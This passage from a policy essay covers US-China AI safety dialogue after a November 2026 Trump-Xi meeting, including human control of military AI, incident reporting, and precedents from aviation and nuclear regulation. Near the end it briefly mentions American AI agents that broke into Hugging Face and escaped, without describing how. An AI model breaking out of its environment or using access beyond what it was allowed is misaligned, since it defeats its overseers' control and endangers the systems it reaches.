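Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's statement did not mention specific limits on military systems. The next day Trump announced that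 he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details.

The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public report from the following week seems to describe its outcome or even confirm that it took place. By early December, the year's results were agreements to keep talking, a planned incident channel and a general commitment to human control. None of these gives a Chinese developer a new reason to test a model, though the exchange on testing might if either government based a requirement on it. The law scholar Gilad Abiri proposed something close to this in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggesting that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

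### What reciprocity would mean

Chinese experts want these exchanges to go both ways. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai said the two countries could learn from each other on subjects including incident reporting, model evaluation and attempts to break models' safeguards. But she said China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict scientific exchange or open-source models.

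Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, took a similar position before the November talks. Its article, reprinted as Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to anyone who fails to report. It also called for China to take a full part in discussions of AI and for more countries to have a say. The proposal for consequences goes further than anything the two governments have announced.

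Aviation offers a partial model. Boeing's experts argued for particular rules, then gave Chinese officials time to weigh the alternatives. Fan Hai-xiang borrowed the Western idea of not punishing pilots who report mistakes, but changed it until his managers would accept it. An American laboratory could similarly explain a test to a Chinese developer, let the developer run it privately on its own model, and leave the Chinese side to decide how to use the result.

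That would meet Cai's objection to passive acceptance, but it would not be reciprocal. The FAA assessed China's oversight without China assessing the FAA's. Chinese officials accepted this when China was a latecomer that needed foreign help and wanted to keep its American routes. China now has advanced AI companies of its own, so its officials have less reason to accept an American assessment. The AP1000 project may be a better precedent, because Chinese regulators trained in the United States and American inspectors practised at Sanmen on a kind of reactor that no American company had yet finished.

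For AI, the United States would have to offer information about its own failures. For example, a Chinese company testing AI agents would want to know how the similar American agents that broke into Hugging Face got out. American officials would have to decide how much of that information would also help someone repeat the attack.

Letting Chinese developers reach their own conclusions takes time, and this approach worked in aviation partly because Chinese officials faced outside pressure. They could debate Boeing's suggestions at their own pace, but they knew that the FAA might restrict Chinese flights if the rules they chose were too weak. A Chinese AI company that studies an American test and decides not to use it currently faces no such threat, unless it sells in Europe or its own regulator starts asking about such tests.
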